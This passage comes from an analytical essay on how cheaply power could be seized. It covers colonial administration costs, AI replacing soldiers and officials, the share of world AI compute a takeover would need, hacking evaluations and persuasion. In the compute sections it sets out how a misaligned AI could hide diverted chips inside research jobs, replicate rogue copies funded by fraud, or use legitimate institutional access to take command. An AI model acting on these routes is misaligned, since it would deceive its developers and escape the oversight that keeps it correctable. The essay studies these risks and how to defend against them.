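Colonized people paid most of the cost of colonial rule. Colonial governments in Africa relied largely on hut taxes, head taxes and taxes on trade, and Indian revenue paid for India's British officials and garrison. Tharoor cites figures from the early twentieth century, when 8,000 British officers in India earned a total of £13.9 million, or about £1,740 each, and 130,000 Indians in government service earned a total of £3.3 million, or about £25 each. British taxpayers paid almost none of these salaries, which together cost a little over a shilling a year per inhabitant of India.

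Holding power can therefore be costly for a society but profitable for its ruler. Let *F* be what the ruler spends on soldiers and officials, *D* the damage that repression and resistance do to everyone else, and *R* the revenue the ruler collects. Holding power costs the society *F* + *D*. Revenue isn't part of that total because it only passes from one person to another. The cost to the ruler is *F* − *R*, which is negative if revenue exceeds spending. If *F* is 4% of national output, *D* is 13% and *R* is 10%, the society loses 17% of its output every year and the ruler gains the equivalent of 6%.

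The damage matters to such a ruler only if it reduces revenue or makes control more expensive. In Myanmar it does both. The World Bank's *Shock Amid Fragility* (2026) estimates a budget deficit of 5.5% of output, with weak tax collection because private firms are struggling. Conscription and displacement have also made it harder for firms to hire. Many young people leave the country to avoid the army, which shrinks both the pool of recruits and the economy that funds the army. Both sides increasingly pay for the war by mining, which depends far less on taxpayers' cooperation than an income tax does.

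Governing with few administrators may do harm that appears much later. In Richens's data, African colonies with more administrators per person grew faster after independence. He thinks the thin staffing itself did harm, because indirect rule made Africans compete with each other for land and political power. His evidence is only a correlation, though it holds when he controls for the conditions that led some colonies to have more staff.

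Holding power usually costs a society more than the seizure did because the costs recur every year, but the ruler can take in enough to cover them. A small group that captured a working state would not need to be rich to keep it, but it would need most of the state's soldiers and officials to keep coming to work, which money can only partly ensure.

### Could AI replace the people a ruler needs?

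Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could free rulers from this dependence. Autonomous weapons and robots would replace soldiers, and AI systems would replace civil servants, all of them loyal to one person or a small group. Strikes would lose much of their force because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could get rid of the allies who helped him win, and might stay in power indefinitely.

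They expect pressure to make AI follow the law, and they don't assume it will be loyal to leaders by default. But in one of their scenarios, a government that fears a rival country buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes obey illegal orders, including ones that could help the head of state carry out a coup.

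This requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues published their argument. The AI would have to outperform the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and public administration, and control robots that could fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Governments or armies would also have to deploy it widely.

AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but as of late 2026 no state has handed its army, police or civil service over to them. Myanmar's army has more reason than most to replace soldiers with machines, which can't desert. Although it has aircraft, including gyrocopters and powered paragliders, ACLED found in August 2026 that emigration was still limiting its ability to fight by shrinking the pool of recruits. But a poor country at war is likely to adopt such technology late, so Myanmar's case is weak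 evidence of how soon the United States or China could do so.

Money might not be much of an obstacle if the technology worked. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Replacing a million security personnel who each work 2,000 hours a year would cost $36 billion a year at $18 an hour, or $2 billion at $1. The robots Todd priced could not yet do a soldier's job, so a ruler might pay these amounts only if more capable robots cost about the same.

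A ruler would benefit from replacing even some of these people. If surveillance software and drones let one loyal officer do the work of ten, a country of 50 million would need 100,000 security personnel instead of the million implied by the planners' ratio. A ruler could select, watch and reward 100,000 people much more easily. In the tax example, police who could punish ten times as many people would raise the threshold for successful resistance from 10,000 people to 100,000. Rulers could therefore become much harder to remove well before the full automation that Davidson and colleagues describe.

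AI would also change how reliably orders get through. In the earlier example, an order that had to pass through five fairly reliable people got through only 59% of the time. If copies of a single AI system, each as reliable as one of those people, held all five posts, they would probably all obey or all refuse, so the order would get through about 90% of the time. But a refusal would leave the ruler with nobody to carry out the order, and anyone who secretly altered the system would control all five posts. A ruler with an AI army would also have to trust its developer, which Davidson and colleagues worry could build in a hidden loyalty to itself.

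The ruler would still need other people. Robots require factories, electricity, spare parts and chips, and few countries can make all of these at home. Until AI could do that work too, he would depend less on sergeants and clerks than on engineers and foreign suppliers, who are fewer but harder to replace.

An AI that gained control before there were capable robots would be in much the same position as a British colonial governor. Unlike the governor, it could supply any number of administrators at little cost, but people would still have to do the policing and the physical work. It could probably get them to continue most of what they were already doing, but would have more trouble getting them to do something they hated.

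A ruler would be most vulnerable while replacing soldiers and officials with AI, because those who saw they were about to become unnecessary would have a strong reason to resist while the ruler still needed them. Davidson and colleagues expect much of the automation to come for ordinary reasons, such as saving money, improving public services or keeping up with a rival army. If so, most people would see no reason to resist until someone at the top misused the systems, and by then it might be too late. They therefore want governments to set limits early, by buying military AI from several suppliers and letting no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

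## How much of the world's AI computing power would a takeover need?

An AI would need chips to run on whether it replaced a ruler's clerks and soldiers or plotted against the ruler. Researchers have counted the world's AI chips fairly carefully, so compute is the easiest of the four inputs to measure.

The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024 and can perform about 2,000 trillion simple operations a second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because data centers need time to install chips, about 16 million were running at that point if installation takes three months on average, or about 12 million if it takes six.

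The total has grown a lot since then. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so roughly 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year. If sales grow 2.5 times in 2026, they would add about 33 million, for a total of about 53 million sold. With a three-month delay between sale and use, a little over 40 million would be running by the end of the year. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which leads to almost the same total.

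### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Hyperscalers are the few companies that own very large data centers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Most of Google's capacity comes from chips it designed itself.

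Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and puts China's share at about an eighth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and finds that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

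The companies that build the most advanced AI systems often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running then.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Share of world |
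|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Together they used about 6 million, or 38%. Much of the rest went to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, to smaller developers' models, and to AI for images, biology and robotics.

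The estimate for OpenAI is one of the better ones, because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that capacity into a number of chips. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when one model made up 60% of the power capacity of the chips Nvidia sold and another made up 40%, it probably added 60 megawatts of the first and 40 of the second. Dividing each figure by the power that one chip of that model needs gives the number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

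The other figures are less certain. The figure for Anthropic comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows how each company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other businesses. To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI uses Nvidia's statements about how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers, then divides that revenue among companies using analysts' estimates and capital spending. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. H100-equivalents also measure a chip's theoretical speed, so two chips with the same rating can do quite different amounts of work if one has more memory or better software.

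### Owning, renting and controlling

SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, owns Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a larger data center nearby to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer may also lack control over the chips its models run on. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, for example, OpenAI may have no power to move those chips to other work.

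The kind of control that matters for a takeover is the power to decide what the chips do against other people's wishes. A company that rents chips has this power only until the provider cuts off its access. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so an AI running on it could be cut off by either the company or the provider. That would put the AI in a weaker position than a coup plotter, whose soldiers can't be switched off remotely.

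Very few people hold the deciding votes in some of these companies. According to Anthropic's filing to go public, which Fortune described in October 2026, a trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A holding company belonging to the seven co-founders has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

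Anthropic owns few chips, but some hyperscalers have similar arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half at Google's parent company, Alphabet, all through shares that carry ten votes each. If Page and Brin agree, these three people can outvote all the other shareholders of the two companies, which own about a third of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Microsoft has no such shareholder, so anyone who wanted to control it by voting would have to win over many investment funds.

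A majority of shareholder votes lets someone choose the directors, who choose the managers, who give orders to engineers. The engineers might refuse, like the colonel in Seoul who stopped his reinforcements at the bridge, and a government might intervene. But a data center needs far fewer people than an army, and they have less reason to ask questions, because an order to start a large computing job looks the same whatever the job is for.

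### How many AI workers could one percent run?

Suppose that someone controls 1% of 15 million H100-equivalents, a round figure for what was running at the end of 2025. That is 150,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of their maximum speed. Then the total is

150,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

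Dividing this by the computing power of a human brain gives a number of workers. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), estimated the brain's computing power in several ways and focused on a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. The last column below repeats the calculation for the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents running in late 2026.

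| Operations a second per brain | Copies on 1% of 15 million | Copies on 1% of 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 12 million | 32 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 120,000 | 320,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1,200 | 3,200 |

Nearly all of the spread in the number of copies comes from estimates of the brain's computing power, which differ by a factor of 10,000. A year of very fast chip production changes the number of copies by less than a factor of three. If the chips reached 20% of their maximum speed instead of 40%, the number would only halve.

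The number of operations a brain performs may also be the wrong number to divide by, because today's AI systems do not work like brains, and an AI as useful as a person may not need as many operations. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) allows a different calculation by estimating how much text existing chips can produce. It calculates how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters that anyone can download. For each request, the chips first process the input and then generate the answer one token at a time. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Epoch AI adjusted its theoretical speeds to match 111 test runs of a closely related model.

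The number of copies of a model that 150,000 H100-equivalents could run at once depends heavily on how much each copy has to read. If each request contains 8,000 tokens, the world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could write about 20 billion tokens a second. If each contains 128,000, they could write only 500 million. These chips made up about 40% of the compute sold by then, so 150,000 H100-equivalents would be about 1/53 of their computing power. At 35 tokens a second per copy, which is Epoch AI's minimum speed for a satisfied user, that could run about 11 million copies with the shorter requests or 270,000 with the longer ones.

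An AI doing a long job has to keep instructions, files and its own earlier steps in context, so the lower figure is the better guide. A copy writing continuously at that speed would produce about 3 million tokens a day, three times the average Meta employee's daily AI use implied by Epoch AI's figures. Counting this way narrows the range from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of about 40 and removes the uncertainty about the brain.

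How much each copy could do remains uncertain. If one copy can't persuade a general to change sides, 270,000 copies may not manage it either, since they will tend to make the same mistakes. The number of copies matters a great deal for work that can be divided among them, such as reading intercepted messages or writing software. Even the lowest figure, 1,200 copies that would not need to sleep, is two-fifths of the roughly 3,000 Europeans who administered the African colonies in the late 1930s.

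### The price of one percent

An H100 cost a little over $2 an hour to rent in 2024, and rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. At $2.50 an hour, renting 150,000 H100-equivalents for a year costs $3.3 billion, and renting 400,000, or 1% of the late-2026 total, costs about $8.8 billion. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

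$8.8 billion is about 0.007% of a gross world product of $128 trillion. This is more than 20 times the running cost of Kokotajlo's imaginary AI, but it supports his general point that the compute for a large political effort could cost a tiny share of world output. However, few organizations could pay that much, and most that could are states or companies with auditors.

A takeover that needed half the world's AI computing power would require resources large enough to show up in economic statistics, at least as construction spending. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 0.8% of gross world product and 3% of American output. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment contributed about 1 percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total.

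### Why nobody can name the fraction

Would 1% be enough? A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let *s* be the taker's share of the world's compute, and let *q* be how much more useful work the taker gets out of each chip than the defenders do. Let *d* be the fraction of everyone else's compute that works on detecting and stopping the takeover. The taker's AI does more work than the defenders' AI if *sq* is greater than (1 − *s*)*d*, which means

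*s* > *d* / (*q* + *d*).

If a group attempting a takeover has AI systems as good as the defenders', and the defenders use 1% of their compute for defense, the group needs about 1% of the world's compute to gain the advantage. If the group's systems are ten times as productive, 0.1% is enough. If the systems are equally good but the defenders use half their compute for defense, the group needs a third of the world's compute.

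Nobody knows the right values. The lead, *q*, could be large if a laboratory's newest, unreleased AI turned against people who had only older systems to defend them. It could also be close to one, because several developers have similar amounts of compute and a laboratory may use other copies of its best system as guards. Those copies would be a poor defense if they shared the goals of the system they were guarding against.

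The defenders' share, *d*, is probably small now. Epoch AI lists three main uses of the hyperscalers' chips: renting them to customers, developing and running AI models, and improving products such as search and advertising. Watching for dangerous AI is not among them. But *d* could rise quickly after an alarm, because an owner with the software ready can move chips within hours from recommending videos to analyzing an attack. In the example with equal systems, a rise in *d* from 1% to 50% raises the share the taker needs from 1% to 33%.

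A takeover's chances of success depend on how long the work can go on before anyone notices. Using the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, 1% of the world's AI compute running at the end of 2025 could do the work of 120,000 people. That is about 2,300 person-years of work in a week, or 60,000 in six months.

If an AI had secretly diverted 1% of the world's AI computing power inside OpenAI, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing. The 90% interval for OpenAI's compute is more than 900,000 H100-equivalents wide, almost six times the diverted amount, so even the best public estimate would have looked the same. OpenAI itself would have lost about 9% of its chips, which is hard to overlook in a company that never has enough. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens has been growing about ten times a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4 times, so the diverted chips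 would usually be ones that somebody else was waiting to use.

An AI could avoid this problem by hiding its own work inside its assigned work. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, where jobs are large and nobody knows beforehand exactly how much compute they should take. An AI that ran such experiments for the company could claim that one of them needed 10% more chips than it did. Whether this would succeed depends on how closely people check the AI's research.

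The formula also leaves out most of what earlier takeovers depended on. It compares how much AI work the taker and the defenders do. A taker that does more can still lose if a few people cut the power, and far less can be enough to win if the taker needs to succeed only once and the defenders are paying attention to something else.

### An AI outside its developer's control

An AI that left its developer's computers would have to find its own chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In its scenario, somebody steals or releases a model, or the model copies itself out. The copies then earn money, use it to buy or rent chips, run more copies on them, and hide from the authorities. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale.

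One of METR's examples is a common fraud in which criminals pose by email as a company's boss or supplier and ask for a payment. METR estimates that rogue AIs could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of that market. If they made $300 million a year and spent it all on renting chips at $2.50 an hour each, they could rent about 13,700 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 25,000 copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 on jobs that involve a lot of reading.

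That is a big criminal organization, but it has only about 0.03% of the compute running in late 2026. Under the formula, defenders with equally good systems could match it by using the same 0.03% of their own compute. The rogue AIs would also have to keep adding compute to avoid falling behind. If the world's compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 each year and theirs stays the same, their share falls by about 85% in two years. Meanwhile, developers would be training better models that the rogue copies do not have.

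METR's scenario is therefore better evidence that an escaped AI could survive than that it could take over. To go from 0.03% of the world's AI compute to 1%, the AI would have to increase its income about thirtyfold, to nearly $9 billion a year, or take control of chips it didn't pay for. Breaking into other people's data centers might cost it much less than renting them. An AI that stayed on its developer's computers and kept the developer's trust would not need to earn more money or seize chips, since Anthropic already had 7% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

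### Few places to capture, few to guard

Single sites now hold large amounts of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had about 760,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May 2026, and that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One percent of the world's late-2026 compute would be equal to about half of Prometheus. Someone attempting a takeover could therefore get that much by controlling one site, or by gaining the cooperation of whoever assigns jobs there, without infiltrating hundreds of companies.

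Such a site is also easy to find and guard. Amazon's campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, needs more than 600 megawatts for its computers alone. Nobody can hide a site that large or run it on a small generator, and its operators or the local power company can shut it down. If five companies own 71% of the world's compute, a government would need to deal with only those five to require emergency switches and inspections for most of it.

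Someone still has to decide to use the switch, and a false alarm is expensive. At $2.50 an hour, an idle Prometheus wastes about $46 million a day, not counting the customers who lose service. A manager with ambiguous evidence would be tempted to wait for more, much as officers in a coup wait to see who is winning. Because Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, switching off one of its systems everywhere would require action by several companies, some of which compete with each other.

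About a quarter of the world's compute belongs to neither the five hyperscalers nor Chinese companies. Some of it is in large, well-known data centers, but much of it is spread among smaller cloud companies and other owners that nobody has fully counted. An escaped AI would most likely rent its chips from this quarter of the supply. The 13,700 chips in the example would be about one in every 700 of the chips in this quarter, so guards at the biggest sites would do little to find the AI.

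The most capable laboratories will likely hold a larger share of the world's AI compute in future. OpenAI and Anthropic together used roughly 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple illustration in which they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Defenders would then struggle to find enough chips outside those two companies to oppose an AI that had taken control inside them.

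## Does cheap access to computer systems give control of institutions?

An AI that couldn't earn enough to rent chips might break into other people's computers instead, and this became very cheap during 2026. In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. It simulates the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, this one has no weak path planted for the AI to find.

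Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, at median costs of $168 and $429 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No AI model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

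GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its true success rate could still be below 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Even at 78%, a successful break-in would cost about $215 on average if every run cost $168.

The conditions favored the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Automatic protection software was running, but no security staff or defensive AI watched the network or responded to the intrusion. The software lacked the latest security updates, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. But it would also have careless employees and forgotten old machines that an intruder could exploit, which Zero Energy lacked.

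The same models do less well on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges built on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of whether people could trick it into helping hackers. But those safeguards are mainly meant to stop users from misusing the model, and might work less well if the model had its own reasons for hacking.

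Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organizations in April, had already caused alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates finding software flaws from exploiting known ones. On an index of about fifteen tests, most of them of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at this and companies had begun to spend far more on the search.

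The CIA approved roughly $12 million in today's prices for overthrowing Mossadeq, which would pay for about 70,000 runs at $168 each. The CIA's money helped change who gave orders to an army, but it is much less clear what 70,000 break-ins would do.

### Reading, disrupting and commanding

An intruder can read an institution's files and messages, disrupt the institution by deleting data or stopping machines, or command it. Commanding an institution means getting it to act as the intruder wants.

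Someone who breaks into an institution's computer systems can secretly read its private messages for a long time. This would be very useful for planning a coup, because the messages might reveal which officers were undecided and what each one wanted or feared. But the institution would still follow its own leaders' orders.

People usually notice disruption quickly, but it can matter a great deal if it is well timed. On the night of South Korea's vote against martial law, an attack on phones and transport might have delayed enough lawmakers to change the result. President Yoon would still have needed soldiers willing to enforce martial law the next morning.

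An intruder can't gain decisive influence just by reading secrets or disrupting systems. A takeover with few resources would also require the ability to give orders that people follow, or some other source of power that reading and disruption could assist. Someone who gets into a minister's email account can send orders in the minister's name, but this will stop working once an official phones to check.

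### Why hackers have to choose

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hacking is a form of subversion, like placing a spy inside a ministry. The attacker secretly enters a system that somebody else designed and turns it against its owner. This takes few resources because the attacker uses the victim's own equipment to do the damage. But it depends on secrecy, since a victim who discovers the intruder can remove it and repair the flaw that let it in.

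Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that an attacker has to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation produces an effect. Intensity is how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches. Control covers both the system the attacker has entered and the effects of the operation. A hurried attacker has less time to study the target, so mistakes and early discovery become more likely. Attacking more targets raises the chance that one of them notices. Gaining more control takes longer and usually means attacking fewer targets. Stuxnet, the computer virus that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, achieved high intensity and fairly good control, but it took about five years to develop.

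Maschmeyer tests this on five operations against Ukraine that he attributes to Russian-sponsored hackers. Russia was one of the world's leading cyber powers, and its hackers knew Ukraine's language and much of its industrial equipment, so the operations should have been easier for them than for most attackers.

| Target or name | Preparation | Effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | About 3 months | Disrupted computers days before a presidential election | Staff restored them within 20 hours |
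| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Staff restored power within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power to part of Kyiv overnight | Staff restored power within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on a huge scale | Spread far beyond Ukraine |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Disrupted a small number of targets | Stayed under control but achieved little |

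Ukraine's 2014 election went ahead because the election commission had backups the hackers had missed. In 2015, after 19 months of preparation, hackers cut power to less than 1% of the population, and workers at the Soviet-era stations switched to manual control. The 2016 operation could in theory have damaged the equipment, but the hackers made a basic error and most of that capability failed. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with soldiers and local allies, and Maschmeyer found no evidence that hacking contributed.

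Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, writes that subversion can aim to manipulate a government, erode its strength, or overthrow it, and concludes that cyber operations can achieve only erosion. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objects that Maschmeyer leaves out several important factors when he judges cyber operations to be of limited use. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, argues that hacking tends to become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent, which would make taking over a country one of the goals it serves worst.

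### NotPetya

NotPetya is the only one of the five operations that Maschmeyer thinks significantly affected the balance of power. It destroyed data on computers across Ukraine in June 2017 and measurably reduced the country's GDP. It also reached companies that had no part in the conflict. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

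Nobody has published the hackers' budget. Even if they spent $10 million, which seems a high estimate for six months' work by a small group, they caused about a thousand times that much damage. But they didn't gain control of any ministry, bank or shipping line. Maersk's managers still ran the company and used their authority to rebuild its network. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia the following February.

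Maschmeyer argues that NotPetya spread so widely because its makers had lost control of it, so his most destructive case was also the one the attackers controlled least. The ratio of damage to cost, which often makes hacking sound powerful, is therefore a bad measure of how cheaply someone could take over an institution. Wiping a shipping company's computers takes much less knowledge of the company than secretly running it from the outside.

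### Does AI loosen the trade-off?

Maschmeyer's evidence comes from human hackers, who needed months to learn how a power station works. His trade-off also assumes that everything else, including the attacker's skill, stays the same. An AI that learns a system a hundred times faster could attack sooner and with better control than those hackers did. It would still have to choose between speed and control at some point, but it would start with much more of both. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

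So his preparation times are probably a poor guide to what an AI would need now. The ways Ukrainians undid the attacks are better evidence, because a backup or a manual switch works just as well against a fast attacker. Zero Energy doesn't test this part of his argument, because its test ended once the models had gained control of the research computers, and nobody tried to take them back.

Secrecy also gets harder as the number of targets grows. Entering 1,000 institutions at $168 each would cost only $168,000, but if each institution independently had a 1% chance of noticing before the intruder was ready, the chance that none of them noticed would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduced each institution's chance of noticing to 0.1%, the chance that none noticed would rise to 37%. An intruder who needed only five institutions would have a 95% chance of going unnoticed even at 1%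 each. A discovery at one institution wouldn't necessarily expose the rest, but investigators often share what they find, and an AI that used similar tools everywhere would be easier to trace.

Criminals have started to use AI, though not in very sophisticated ways. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). All of them exploited familiar kinds of weakness, which AI let the attackers do faster and more cheaply.

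### Institutions that let software act on its own

Access to an institution's computers comes much closer to control when the institution lets software act without human approval. In February 2016, hackers sent payment orders for about $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in the name of Bangladesh's central bank, which had an account there. The New York bank paid out $101 million because the orders looked genuine and such payments were routine. For a few hours, the hackers controlled part of a major institution, but only for this one routine task. The New York bank held up the rest of the orders, partly because a word in some of them matched a name on a sanctions list. Another bank noticed a spelling mistake and stopped $20 million, which left the thieves with $81 million, or about 9% of what they had requested.

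An institution may also trust its software more than it trusts people. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money was missing. Many of the accused said the software was wrong, but for years the Post Office and the courts did not believe them. No hacker was involved, but someone able to alter those records secretly could have chosen whom the Post Office prosecuted, and the investigators, lawyers and judges would have thought they were doing their jobs properly.

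Maschmeyer writes that hackers can reach only the processes that computers control, and in an essay for the Modern War Institute he accepts that computerizing more of society creates new liabilities. As institutions hand more decisions to software, hackers can reach more of what those institutions do. The Ukrainian power workers could switch to manual control because their stations still had the equipment and people who knew how to use it. An institution that had replaced such people with AI would not have this fallback.

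Even so, the intruder could command only what the institution had left to the software. An intruder in a payment system could send money but couldn't pass a law. The owners could also take the system back once they saw what it was doing. To keep command, the intruder would need to control whatever the owners could use to discover and reverse the damage, such as audits, security monitoring and backups. In many institutions, different people manage these, so capturing them all is hard. But if one AI system did the accounts, checked them and watched the network for intruders, a single break-in could be enough.

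An AI that an institution employed in those jobs wouldn't need to break in, because it would have a legitimate account, and its unusual actions could pass for ordinary work. For a misaligned AI, this is probably a better route to command than hacking into institutions that don't employ it, and the institution would bear most of the cost because it pays for the AI. But this route depends on people deciding to give one system that much authority.

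### Repairing the flaws

Defenders can use the same models. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. It offered them up to $100 million worth of use. Epoch AI found that 21 large organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. One partner, Palo Alto Networks, said AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

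Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, widely used software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The volunteers who maintain curl had already searched its code with several AI tools. This result is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that after enough searching, software may have few flaws left that current models can find, at least until somebody adds new code or builds a better model.

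Finding a flaw protects users only after someone repairs it and they install the repair. Large companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Before installing an update, a hospital or power company has to check that it won't break something. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that a defender's AI can do serious harm by shutting down the wrong machine, whereas an attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try somewhere else.

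Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic also decided who could start repairing their systems first. Until the others catch up, the developer of a new model has a way into systems whose owners don't know they are vulnerable. If the model were misaligned, it would be most dangerous during those months, and its developers would be best placed to notice.

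## How much political influence can persuasion buy?

Persuasion is the last of the four inputs in the argument that controlling a society takes few resources. Its most obvious use in a democracy is to win votes. Political scientists have measured how well campaigns do this, and their best experiments support "minimal effects", the finding that most campaigning changes few votes.

In these experiments, a real campaign contacts some voters, chosen at random, and leaves others alone. Researchers compare how the two groups vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such studies of mail, phone calls, home visits and advertisements in American elections, and ran nine new ones with a door-to-door canvassing organization.

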